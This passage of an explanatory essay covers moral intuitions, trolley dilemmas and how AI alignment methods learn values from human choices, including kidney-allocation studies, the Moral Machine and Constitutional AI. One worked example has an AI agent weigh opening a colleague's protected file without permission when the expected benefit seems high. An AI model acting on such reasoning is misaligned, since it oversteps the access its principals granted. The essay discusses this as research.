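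### Utilitarian intuitions

Utilitarians also rely on a moral intuition. Someone who pushes the man to save the five assumes that we should do whatever produces the most well-being, and she cannot derive this principle from the number of people on the track. If we should distrust moral intuitions because evolution produced them, we should apparently distrust this one too. The philosopher Richard Joyce has used a more careful evolutionary argument to conclude that all our moral judgements are unjustified.

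Greene accepts that utilitarianism rests on intuitions. But according to Königs, he argues that these intuitions concern general principles instead of particular acts, and that they differ psychologically from gut reactions. Singer similarly thinks the belief that five deaths are worse than one is a rational intuition, and that it does not seem to be a product of our evolutionary past.

The reply only partly succeeds. A deontologist can agree that five deaths are worse than one and still deny that every means of preventing the worse outcome is permissible. The utilitarian needs the stronger claim that we should always bring about the best outcome, and many people stop finding this obvious when they hear about the surgeon who kills one patient to save several others. A utilitarian can insist that the general principle is more trustworthy than the judgement that the surgeon acts wrongly, but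 she needs a reason other than its generality, since people have sincerely held many bad general principles.

### A common currency

In *Moral Tribes* (2013), Greene offers a more practical case for utilitarianism. He distinguishes two kinds of conflict. In a conflict of "Me" against "Us", someone takes advantage of their own group, as when a herder grazes too many sheep on common land. Moral intuitions such as guilt and anger at cheats help groups prevent this. In a conflict of "Us" against "Them", each group has its own intuitions about what is fair. One tribe of herders gives every family the same number of sheep, another gives larger families more, and each thinks the other's system is wrong.

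Since their intuitions are part of the problem, Greene thinks the tribes need a metamorality, his term for a moral system that settles disputes between groups with different moralities. He proposes utilitarianism, because everyone cares about the quality of their own and other people's experience, and everyone can understand the idea of counting people equally. The tribes can therefore use well-being as a common currency for comparing their values. They would stop arguing about whether large families deserve more sheep and ask which system makes people's lives go better.

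Königs sees a conflict between Greene's two reasons for choosing utilitarianism. Greene wants a metamorality built on values that people already share, but he also thinks utilitarianism becomes attractive once we have learned from science to distrust some of our intuitions. Many of those intuitions are widely shared, so discarding them moves us away from what people already agree on. Utilitarianism is also notorious for conclusions that most people reject.

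Greene could reply that the tribes only need to share happiness as a common measure of value, and don't have to welcome every trade-off it implies. But people can agree that happiness matters without agreeing that it is all that matters. A herder who thinks his family earned its land may accept that redistributing it would make people happier and still call it theft.

Using utilitarianism as a common currency for resolving moral conflict is more plausible for institutions than for individuals. Freiman discusses this institutional use in *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition*. A health service can compare treatments by how much good they do without expecting a nurse to be impartial between her own mother and other patients.

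### Haidt's pluralism

Haidt draws a different lesson from moral disagreement. In *The Righteous Mind* he compares morality to taste, and utilitarianism to a restaurant that serves only one flavour. He warns against anyone who claims to have found the one true morality for all times and places, especially if it rests on a single foundation. He thinks liberals should recognise that loyalty, authority and purity can hold communities together, and that conservatives who defend these values may see something liberals miss.

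Haidt faces the same difficulty as Greene. Moral foundations theory describes what people care about, but it doesn't show that they are right to. People have used purity to condemn interracial marriage and authority to excuse obedience to tyrants. We need a moral standard to judge which uses of a foundation deserve respect, and the theory's questionnaire can't supply one.

Haidt does have such a standard for public policy. He says he doesn't know which ethical theory is best for private life, but he sees no convincing alternative to utilitarianism for making laws in diverse Western democracies. He calls his version Durkheimian, after the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, who emphasised people's need to belong to groups with shared rules. In his view, laws should aim at the greatest total good, but lawmakers should remember that people do badly when their communities break down.

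This brings Haidt's view of policy closer to Greene's than his pluralist psychology suggests. If a town were deciding whether to build a clinic on an old war cemetery, both would ask which choice is better for people overall. Haidt would probably worry more about the slow harm of losing a place where the town gathers to remember its dead, and be less confident that planners could estimate it. But if the clinic clearly did more good even after counting that loss, Haidt, as a utilitarian about policy, would also favour building it. On this view, loyalty matters to lawmakers because of what it does for people.

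### Reflective equilibrium

Most moral philosophers use a method that the American philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, rather than discarding a whole class of intuitions or accepting them all. A person starts with her judgements about cases and the principles she finds plausible. When they conflict, she revises whichever seems less credible, and continues until they fit together. In the "wide" version she also considers rival theories and relevant facts, including facts about psychology.

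Suppose someone believes that we should minimise deaths, that the bystander may pull the lever, and that the surgeon must not kill his patient to save more lives. Her principle conflicts with her verdict on the surgeon, but she is surer of the verdict, so she limits the principle to cases in which nobody uses the victim as a means. She then learns that personal force affects people's judgements, and notices that she would drop the man on the footbridge through a trapdoor but not push him. Her revised principle forbids both, so she decides that using the trapdoor is wrong too.

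Singer thinks this method is misguided, because fitting a theory to untrustworthy intuitions won't make the theory better. As Berker notes, the philosopher Folke Tersman replies that wide reflective equilibrium can allow for untrustworthy intuitions. If research shows that an intuition is unreliable, a person should take that into account and can give the intuition less weight. This seems right, but she still has to judge how much less weight to give it.

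More practically, if a judgement can reverse within a week for no good reason, someone who builds a theory around it might have built a different one a week later. The order in which she considers cases may matter too, as it did in the experiments on the switch and the push. Each order could lead her to a different stable set of views, and she would have no reason to think the one she reached was better.

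Rawls wanted people to use only their considered judgements, which they make calmly and with confidence. This restriction helps less than one would hope, because philosophers who said they had stable opinions about trolley cases were just as affected by the order of the cases as other philosophers. A better filter would be to judge each case several times, in different orders and wordings, and rely mainly on the verdicts that stay the same.

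This filter would not favour the intuitions that Greene prefers. The order of the cases affected verdicts on the switch more than verdicts on the push, and verdicts on the surgeon were the most stable over time. So if instability is a reason for distrust, the utilitarian answer to the switch case is more suspect than the deontological answer about the surgeon. But a stable judgement can still be wrong, since prejudices can last a lifetime.

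### Facts and moral premises

The table shows what each of the main claims depends on.

| Claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Personal force affects people's answers | Experiments on behaviour, which support it |
| Personal force is morally irrelevant | A moral premise that few people dispute |
| We should therefore approve of the push | A further moral premise, which double effect contradicts |
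| Automatic responses work badly on unfamiliar problems | Evidence about learning, and a moral standard for what counts as working badly |
| Deontological judgements are automatic and utilitarian ones are not | Evidence about mental processes, which is disputed |
| Groups should settle disputes by comparing well-being | Evidence that they share this value, and a moral premise that it should take priority |
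| Loyalty, authority and purity deserve respect | Evidence about what they do for communities, and a moral premise about which effects are good |

Better experiments could settle the disputed claim about mental processes, but the argument from unfamiliar problems would still need a standard for good moral judgement. A utilitarian would check whether people's judgements led to the best outcomes, and a deontologist would check whether they respected people's rights, so the two could run the same experiment on automatic responses and disagree about which participants had made mistakes.

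## Learning moral values from people's choices

Someone who wants a machine to respect human values could collect people's judgements about many cases and let a computer find the weights that best predict them. She might hope to avoid the dispute between utilitarians and deontologists this way, because she would not have to program in a theory. Developers train language models in a similar way, by asking people which of two responses they prefer. The method works only if people's choices are a good guide to their values.

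### Turning choices into weights

Suppose two patients need a kidney and only one is available. Researchers describe each patient by a few features, such as how many years of life the transplant would add and how many dependants the patient has. They ask a person to choose between many such pairs. The usual way to analyse the answers is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

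$$\ln \frac{P(\text{choose } A)}{P(\text{choose } B)} = \sum_F \beta_F\,(A_F - B_F)$$

Here $A_F$ and $B_F$ are the two patients' values on feature $F$, and $\beta_F$ is the weight the person gives to that feature. The computer searches for the weights that make the person's answers most probable.

Suppose someone's weights are 0.1 per life-year and 0.4 per dependant. Patient A would gain ten more years than Patient B, but B has two more dependants. A leads by 10 × 0.1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the probability of choosing A is

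$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.2}} \approx 0.55$$

If the person judges this pair twice, the two answers will differ about half the time (2 × 0.55 × 0.45), even though the weights stay the same. If A would gain 30 more years instead of ten, the lead would be 2.2 and the person would choose A 90 per cent of the time, so two answers would differ only 18 per cent of the time.

The weights reflect how consistent the choices are as well as how important each factor is. Doubling both weights would leave the patients in the same order but raise the chance of choosing A in the first example from 55 to 60 per cent.

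### How stable are choices about kidneys?

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, first measured how much such choices change over time. They showed people 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise. The researchers analysed the answers of 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

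When nearly everybody agreed about a pair, people gave their usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time. On controversial pairs, they departed from it around 10 to 18 per cent of the time, according to the paper's summary, but the paper's averages for individual pairs range only from 10 to 14 per cent. Only five of the 52 people in the second study answered each of the six pairs the same way every time.

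These figures count departures from a person's usual answer, so they can't be compared directly with the 14 per cent of ratings that crossed the midpoint when people judged sacrificial dilemmas twice, a week apart. Someone who chooses Patient A eight times out of ten departs from his usual answer 20 per cent of the time, but two of his answers picked at random would differ 36 per cent of the time.

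Careless clicking probably explains little of this. In the second study, people had to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2 per cent of the time on the repeated pairs. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual one. Near-ties explain more, since people's answers on the controversial pairs were less stable when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

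Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. In the second study, models of the same person from different sessions made the same prediction for 80 per cent of all possible pairs, on average, compared with 73 per cent for models of two different people. This gap may understate how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because each model in the same-person comparison was fitted to only one session's answers and so contains more random error than the models used to compare different people, which were fitted to all of a person's sessions.

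A simulated person who always followed fixed rules agreed with himself 89 per cent of the time. The researchers take the gap between 89 and 80 per cent as evidence that real people change how they decide. This evidence is weak, because someone with fixed weights and some randomness in their answers would also fall short of 89 per cent.

In a larger, later study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) used eight features and analysed answers from 404 people who had completed three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. Models fitted to the same person's answers in two sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

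People with steady answers came to rely more on whichever feature mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. A machine should probably follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone cannot show which happened. People whose answers and fitted models were both unstable kept using many features but changed how much weight they gave each one.

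The researchers then tested how well models could predict answers left out of their training. With a separate model for each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both ways than for people who were stable in both. When a single language model was trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points. Predictions for the unstable group also tended to get worse as the number of questions since the training session increased.

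Some of this error is unavoidable. If a person chooses each of two patients half the time, any fixed prediction will be wrong half the time, even if the model has the right weights. So a high error rate doesn't by itself show that a model has learned the wrong values.

### What the choices leave out

A model can also predict people's choices well without capturing their reasons for them. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans, who imagined they were helping a hospital committee write rules for allocating kidneys. They discussed which patient features should count, chose one patient from each of three pairs, and explained their choices.

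Half of the participants used thresholds or other rules that a simple sum of weights cannot express. One cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many, because it would be terrible for even one child to lose a parent. A model that adds 0.4 per dependant would score a patient with three dependants 0.8 higher than a patient with one, but this participant would rank them equally on this factor. A model of this kind fitted to such a person's answers would underestimate the difference between no dependants and one, and overestimate the difference between one and three.

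The weight of one feature could also depend on another. Some participants thought only young dependants mattered. Another participant gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar.

Participants also had different reasons for valuing the same feature. Some cared about time on the waiting list because it suggested urgent need, some because it meant years of suffering on dialysis, and others because they thought it fair to serve people in order. These reasons often favour the same patient, but they conflict if a patient who has just joined the list has only a year to live. A single weight on waiting time doesn't record which reason a person had.

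Four participants changed their minds as they talked. One had said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't matter, but then used them as a sign of quality of life. Six said they were unsure of their judgements. One chose a patient and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." The other patient's claim still troubled this participant, as Williams would expect, but a table of choices would show only which patient received the kidney.

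Giving people only two options hides such doubts. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) raises the same objection to the data that developers use to align AI systems, because people must always state a preference and cannot say that two options are incomparable. Requiring a preference can make a rational person look irrational, as with Ben, who had no ranking between the hospice and the school.

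An "I can't decide" button would reveal these gaps, but the hospital would still have to give the kidney to somebody. Asking participants for their reasons should help too, although Haidt would warn that they may have made up some of those reasons after choosing.

### The Moral Machine and voting by averages

A personal adviser could use one person's weights, but a driverless car affects many people who disagree. The largest attempt to collect their judgements was the Moral Machine, a website that also hosted the trolley survey in 42 countries. Visitors decided whom a driverless car should kill when its brakes failed. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the victims' number, age, sex and social status, whether they were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve.

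In 2018 Edmond Awad and colleagues reported about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Awad and colleagues also grouped countries with similar answers into three clusters:

- a Western cluster, including North America and much of Europe
- an Eastern cluster, including Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia
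- a Southern cluster, including much of Latin America and some countries with French influence.

The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Bago and colleagues later used the same three groups in their trolley experiments.

In the same year, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, who included some of the survey's creators, proposed turning the answers into a voting rule. They argued that when people cannot agree on ethical principles, a machine could follow the collective view instead. Their method has three steps:

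1. Fit a model similar to Bradley-Terry to the answers of each of about 1.3 million people.
2. Average everybody's weights.
3. In a new dilemma, use the average weights to score each option, and choose the one with the highest score.

Under their assumptions, many ordinary voting rules would pick the same option if the whole population voted, so the car doesn't need to simulate an election each time.

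Averaging people's weights can give a different result from a majority vote. Suppose three people vote on the first pair of kidney patients. Two have the weights from the earlier example, so they favour A by 0.2. The third gives each dependant a weight of 0.8 and favours B by 0.6. On average B leads by about 0.07 and gets the kidney, although two of the three preferred A. People who answer more consistently also tend to get larger weights, so they could have more influence unless the designers put everyone's weights on the same scale.

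Even on a common scale, a minority can win a smaller share of disputed cases than its share of the population. Michael Feffer, Hoda Heidari and Zachary Lipton (2023) found this when they studied a population with two groups. For example, suppose that 70 per cent of people care only about one feature, 30 per cent care only about another, and every mix of differences between the options is equally likely. The minority would then win about 26 per cent of the disputes. A minority of 10 per cent would win about 7 per cent.

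Other critics object to the survey's questions. In 2020 Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported that when people could also choose to treat both sides equally, most did so for features such as sex and social status. The original survey had required respondents to pick a victim, which made them seem more willing to discriminate than they were. An ethics commission set up by the German government had already said in 2017 that driverless cars must not choose victims by personal features such as age or sex. Even if most people prefer to spare the young, showing that a car should do so requires a further moral argument.

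The visitors were also disproportionately young men, and the survey was not designed to test whether they would give the same answers a week later. With so many people, random changes in their answers would largely cancel out, but a bias from the wording or the choice of scenarios would not.

### Values and mistakes

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises AI developers for using preferences as a substitute for values. The two can differ because people make mistakes. For example, someone may value her health and still choose to smoke. To learn her values from her choices, an observer has to know which choices were mistakes.

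Behaviour alone cannot settle this, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns what she wants into actions and includes all her biases. Together these produce her behaviour $\pi$:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer sees only $\pi$. In the proof, $\pi$ already includes what she would do in every possible situation, so watching her for longer would not help.

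Their example is a poker game in which Alice has a strong hand, Bob is playing very confidently, and Alice decides to match his bet. There are two explanations:

- Alice wants the money, and judges from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker than hers.
- Alice wants Bob to win because she is attracted to him, and judges from his confidence that his hand is stronger.

She takes the same action in pursuit of opposite goals. In real life we could watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but we would then be making an assumption about her planner, namely that she acts sensibly on what she wants.

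For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour. This proves that everything a person does is compatible with every set of values.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's choices, as Occam's razor recommends, doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. By this measure, one of the simplest explanations is that a person wants nothing and just acts as she does. Another is that she wants to do exactly what she does, so she never makes a mistake.

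They also show that every explanation has an opposite that is about equally simple. A nurse who wants to heal her patients and usually succeeds behaves exactly like a nurse who wants to harm them and usually fails. To get the opposite explanation, we only have to put a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function.

They argue, but do not prove, that the explanation most of us would find reasonable is more complicated than these, because it would have to describe every human bias in detail, including how much more people will pay for chocolate after thinking about the last digits of their social security number. The argument is not decisive, since a complicated explanation can still be the simplest one that fits. But the problem of the opposite nurse remains even if the argument is wrong.

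### What an observer has to assume

An observer therefore needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. The Bradley-Terry model already makes one, because it assumes that people usually choose the option they value more. This rules out the nurse who usually fails to do so. The model also assumes that people's mistakes are random and more common when the options are close in value.

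The assumption causes trouble when mistakes are systematic. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that people judged the switch case more harshly right after judging the push. A model that learned only from answers given in that order would treat the extra harshness as part of people's values.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers how to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning how to get what she wants. If we assume only that her average results approach those of the best fixed strategy, we can infer her favourite option in each situation, but generally not how she ranks the others. If we assume that she makes random mistakes that follow the Bradley-Terry model, we can estimate more of her values and bound the error. However, the paper acknowledges that this assumption does not capture the limits of human reasoning.

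*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) assumes instead that people value many things as means to other things they value. A machine could then predict that someone who cares about her family's safety would want to prevent a catastrophe she has never thought about. This is plausible for catastrophes but less helpful for the footbridge case, where people disagree about whether we should avoid killing only because doing so keeps people alive or also for its own sake.

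Armstrong and Mindermann are hopeful that researchers can find a small set of suitable assumptions. People often agree about when someone else is irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. For example, nearly everyone would say that a person's social security number should not affect what she pays for chocolate, and a machine could assume this too.

### Which trolley answer is the mistake?

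People share no such assumption about the trolley cases. Suppose a woman would pull the lever but would not push the man. Her two answers fit at least three accounts of her values:

| What she values | Her mistake | What a machine with her values would do |
|---|---|---|
| Saving as many lives as possible | Horror stops her from pushing | Pull the lever and push |
| Saving lives without using anyone as a means | None | Pull the lever but not push |
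| Never killing anyone | Pulling a lever doesn't feel to her like killing | Neither |

Greene's argument for distrusting deontological intuitions favours the first account, while a defender of double effect would prefer the second. Thomson's later view that the bystander may not turn the trolley fits the third better, at least in these two cases. More answers from the woman would not show which account is right, because defenders of each account could explain any answer that didn't fit as another mistake.

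Greene might reply that his evidence goes beyond behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that we could discover what Alice wanted by examining the steps of her reasoning, if we knew what each step meant. Brain research might similarly show that an alarm-like emotion stops the woman from pushing. But we would still have to decide whether the alarm interferes with her values or is one of them, and Berker's objection was that we cannot learn this from a scan.

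Researchers could also ask her which of her answers she thinks is the mistake, since they can't tell from her choices alone. But her answer could also change from one time to the next, so they would have to ask more than once.

A developer who fits weights to people's answers therefore takes a side in the dispute, perhaps without noticing. A model that includes only the number of lives at stake will treat people's refusal to push the man off the footbridge as random error, and may recommend pushing him. If the model also includes a feature for using somebody as a means, it will treat the refusal as a value and may recommend against pushing.

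## What an agent could be given when values conflict

When people's answers conflict, their choices alone can't show which answer is mistaken, so anyone who builds an agent needs another way to decide. The agent could follow what people would want after more thought, a single numerical ranking, terms that people could agree on, written principles, or several values at once. Each option relies on an assumption about human values, and the psychology is relevant to all of these assumptions.

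### What people would want if they knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, made the most ambitious proposal. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he argued that a superintelligent AI should start from what humanity would want if people knew more, had more time to think, were closer to their own ideals, and had lived together longer.

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would respect his choice without giving him what he wants. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, which he sincerely believes is never a good reason to kill. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of what Fred wants.

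The same test could apply to someone who would pull the lever but not push the man. The AI should treat her objection to pushing as a mistake if it would fade as she learned more and thought longer, and respect it if it would grow stronger.

Yudkowsky expected this approach to work poorly for some wishes. He used "spread" for cases where nobody can predict what a person would come to want, and "muddle" for cases where her wishes contradict each other. He thought the AI should leave a question open, call a programmer or shut down, rather than guess, when people's wishes are too chaotic. It should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about.

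The proposal works only if people's wishes converge, at least on the questions that matter. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists possible failure to converge among the proposal's main problems, and Yudkowsky accepted that enough spread would defeat the plan. He also accepted that most people might converge on something terrible, such as a rule that lets anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them. As a safeguard, he considered a "Last Judge" who could examine the outcome and switch the AI off. But the judge would have to rely on her present intuitions, including any that longer reflection would correct.

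Yudkowsky called the essay obsolete before finishing it, because he had confused a procedure for finding out what people want with a description of a good world to live in. He kept the idea of a starting procedure that people could later replace.

### Does reflection bring people together?

Nobody can run the experiment Yudkowsky imagines, but shorter periods of reflection give some evidence. The philosophy classes on eating meat shifted many students' views in the same direction, and people who answered dilemmas twice more often switched to accepting the harm than to refusing it.

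Professional philosophers have spent years on moral dilemmas but still disagree about whether to turn the trolley, and the order in which they see the cases affects their judgments as much as anyone else's. If order has lasting effects, the same person could reach different conclusions depending on which arguments she met first. Yudkowsky foresaw that different starting procedures might lead to different results, and he accepted this as long as each result was a good place to live. Whoever chooses the procedure therefore has a good deal of influence over the result.

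Reflection can also make each person more consistent while increasing disagreement between people. In the kidney studies, people with steady answers came to rely more on whichever feature already mattered most to them. Suppose Carla slightly favours younger patients and Dev slightly favours patients with children. If each comes to rely more on the feature they favour, each will contradict themselves less often, but they will disagree about more patients.

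None of this shows that convergence is impossible, because a few weeks of choosing between imaginary patients is weak evidence of what decades of shared experience would do. Yudkowsky guessed that people would agree most where the need was most obvious. That is plausible, but those are the cases where an AI least needs guidance.

### One utility function

Many AI researchers represent a person's values as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. The agent then chooses the action with the highest expected number. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that this approach requires too much of people.

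A utility function has to rank any two options as better, worse or equally good, so it can't represent gaps like Ben's between the hospice and the school. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person choosing between a democracy where she risks severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may have no preference between them without thinking them equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite experiments that found such gaps in people's preferences.

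The numbers must also stay the same across contexts. In the war dilemma, people gave much less weight to civilians who had supported the war. A designer can handle this by including consent in the description of the outcome, so that the death of someone who supported the war and the death of someone who opposed it get different numbers.

The same repair makes no sense for order effects. A designer could make the function fit the answers perfectly by giving the workman's death one value for people who have just read about the footbridge and another for people who have not. But hardly anyone would accept that how bad a death is depends on what someone was reading. So the designer has to decide which effects of context reflect a person's values and which are errors.

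Systems that learn by reward usually have a narrower type of utility function, which adds up a reward for each step:

$$U = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is what the agent does, and $R$ is the reward. Rewarding acts this way causes trouble with promises. If Mary gives a friend £10 on Friday, she may be keeping a promise she made on Monday or just being generous. If the description of Friday leaves out what happened on Monday, both acts get the same reward. Designers can add the promise to the description, but only if they think of it in advance.

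A function that ranks whole histories avoids this problem but fits behaviour too easily. Someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges may like apples more, or she may want exactly that sequence of purchases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest narrowing the possible explanations by assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. This would help rule out the explanation that the nurse wants to harm her patients and always fails, but it is another assumption that behaviour alone can't prove.

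They also object that a preference records which option someone favours but not why. They propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person first judges the options by several separate values, then combines these judgements as far as she can, which may leave some options unranked, and finally acts on the result. This model fits the kidney interviews, where people valued time on the waiting list for different reasons, and allows for Guzmán's finding that people weigh values afresh in each situation.

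Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role instead of trying to satisfy preferences. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should behave as a good assistant would, and the people it affects should agree on what that means. They offer this as a research programme rather than a proof. Their approach does not need one ranking of everything, but conflicts can still arise within a role, as when an assistant has to choose between being kind and being frank.

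### What the affected people could agree to

Two of the researchers behind that proposal also helped develop a contractualist one. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that AI systems should aim at what the affected people would agree to in a fair negotiation. People could keep their different values, since they would only have to accept common terms.

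As in the psychological theory, an agent could simulate the negotiation or follow a rule instead. In one version of the proposal, it chooses the method $m$ that maximises

$$E\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m,x_m)\right]$$

Here $x_m$ is the arrangement the method leads to, $\Delta u_i$ is what person $i$ gains from it compared with not cooperating, and $C$ is the cost of using the method.

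Suppose an AI agent needs a protected file but can't reach the colleague who owns it. Following the rule against opening other people's files takes 1 unit of effort and changes nothing, so the result is 0 − 1 = −1. Simulating a negotiation takes 5 units. If opening the file would benefit the owner and the user by 4 each, the result is 4 × 4 − 5 = 11, so the simulation is worthwhile. If they would gain only 1 each, the result is 1 × 1 − 5 = −4, which is worse than −1, so the agent should follow the rule. This choice is difficult because the agent has to estimate the gains before simulating the negotiation.

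Levine and colleagues tested four language models on 240 cases of this sort. In half of them, breaking the rule would benefit everybody, and in the other half it would benefit only the rule-breaker. Models that followed rules did well when only the rule-breaker would benefit, but poorly when everybody would. Models that simulated a negotiation were almost always right, but wrote the longest answers. When the models had to choose a method for each case, their results fell in between. Choosing a method helped the smallest model, o4-mini, the most.

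"Right" here means agreeing with answers that the researchers chose according to their own theory. Many people would disagree with those answers. Most participants in the first study of damage to a neighbour's property rejected every offer they saw.

The theory works best when everyone can gain. Levine and colleagues imagine a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. If all the neighbours have agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve, an agent that understands the purpose of the ban could support an exception. The theory gives no single answer to the footbridge case, because the man would refuse to be pushed if he knew he was the one on the bridge, but should agree if he did not know which person he would be. Levine and colleagues mention choosing without this knowledge, behind a "veil of ignorance", as another method an agent might use, so the answer would depend on the method.

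### Written principles

Developers can also write down how a model should behave. In Constitutional AI, as Levine and colleagues describe it, a model drafts an answer, criticises it against a written list of principles and then revises the answer. The developers train the model on the revised answers, then use the same principles to judge further answers and train the model on those judgements. Deliberative alignment, a related method, teaches the model to reason about written policies before it answers.

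A list of principles settles conflicts only if it includes a way to rank or weigh the principles. In a strict ranking, the higher principle wins even if it matters little in the case at hand. If "do not kill" comes above "save lives", the agent may neither push the man nor pull the lever, even to save a million people. Such an agent is predictable but unlike most people, who compromised at least once in the war dilemma. Weighing the principles case by case, as Ross recommended, is closer to ordinary judgement. But it leaves much of the decision to the model, and two models with the same principles could act differently.

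Even a single rule needs interpretation. A sign that reads "emergency vehicles only" should probably let through a doctor driving her own car to an emergency, but not an ambulance driver on his way to a party.

Yudkowsky was scathing about short lists of moral principles, and said that if he dared to write down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He thought such lists would leave out most of what people care about, and that the words would make sense only to a mind that already had human emotions. The second objection is weaker now, since language models learn from human writing how people use words such as "helpful" and "cruel", but the first still holds.

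### Keeping several values apart

Pluralists think an agent should represent a conflict between values instead of removing it. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 172 papers and defines value alignment as a continuing process that includes balancing the conflicting demands of different groups. On this view, developers shouldn't expect to find the right values once and install them.

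One way to represent a conflict is to score each option separately on every value. An agent ranks one option above another only if it is at least as good on all of them and better on one. In the footbridge case, pushing scores higher on saving lives but lower on not using people, so the agent ranks neither option above the other. It can still reject a push that would save nobody. This method assumes much less about people's preferences than a utility function does, because it allows them to leave some pairs of options unranked.

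When the agent has no ranking of the values, it can hand the decision to a person. A hospital committee may have time for this, but in the trolley case there is no time to wait for a reply. Leaving the question open has the same result as refusing to push, so the designers have to choose a default. They can't simply copy people's preference for inaction, because it was fairly unstable when people took the CNI test twice.

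Pluralists can also ask an agent to represent the spread of opinion in a population. If 70 per cent of people would give a kidney to Patient A, an agent that reproduced this spread would choose A seven times out of ten. It would treat two identical pairs of patients differently 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), which seems unfair. An adviser could report the disagreement without choosing a patient at random.

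### Language models and the kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people who had faced the same choices in earlier studies. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, three versions of Gemini (1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro), DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Later models may behave differently.

In the first experiment, patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants, and each model answered the same 14 questions 60 times. Like people, the models mostly favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. They were less reliable about dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer.

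The models' answers were also much more uniform than people's. About 17 per cent of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6 per cent of answers from the eight models for which the researchers list a figure. This comparison is a little unfair because it compares many people with one model, and a single person might answer just as uniformly. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a single model may advise many people, so what matters is whether its answers reflect the range of human opinion.

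Offering a coin flip is a better test of whether a model can express doubt. People often chose it, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models, but still much less than people. Replacing the coin flip with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made some difference to a few models, but indecision remained rare.

The models also combined values more rigidly than people did. In a second experiment, 289 people and the models compared eight types of patient. People generally put age first, but might choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and also had a history of cancer. Both DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker. These four models behaved as if they were following a strict ranking of principles, although nobody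 had given them one for the task.

When nearly everyone preferred the same patient, the models chose that patient too. On several controversial pairs, most models chose the patient whom most people had turned down. The models tended to give more weight than people did to the years a transplant would add, and less to time on the waiting list.

Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 30 choices from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more from each. The best, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58 to 77 per cent correct, which made it about as accurate as a simple decision tree. When the data included coin flips, it improved from 45 to 66 per cent. The trained models did express indecision, but more than 60 per cent of their coin flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three quarters of the flips that people made. As in the earlier kidney studies,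 some of these errors are unavoidable because people's own choices are unstable.

### The same principle in different words

Uniform answers to a fixed question don't show that a model will apply a principle consistently when the question changes. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested this consistency in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They wrote scenarios about conflicts such as fairness against efficiency. For each scenario, they wrote three versions of the question for each of three ethical theories (deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics).

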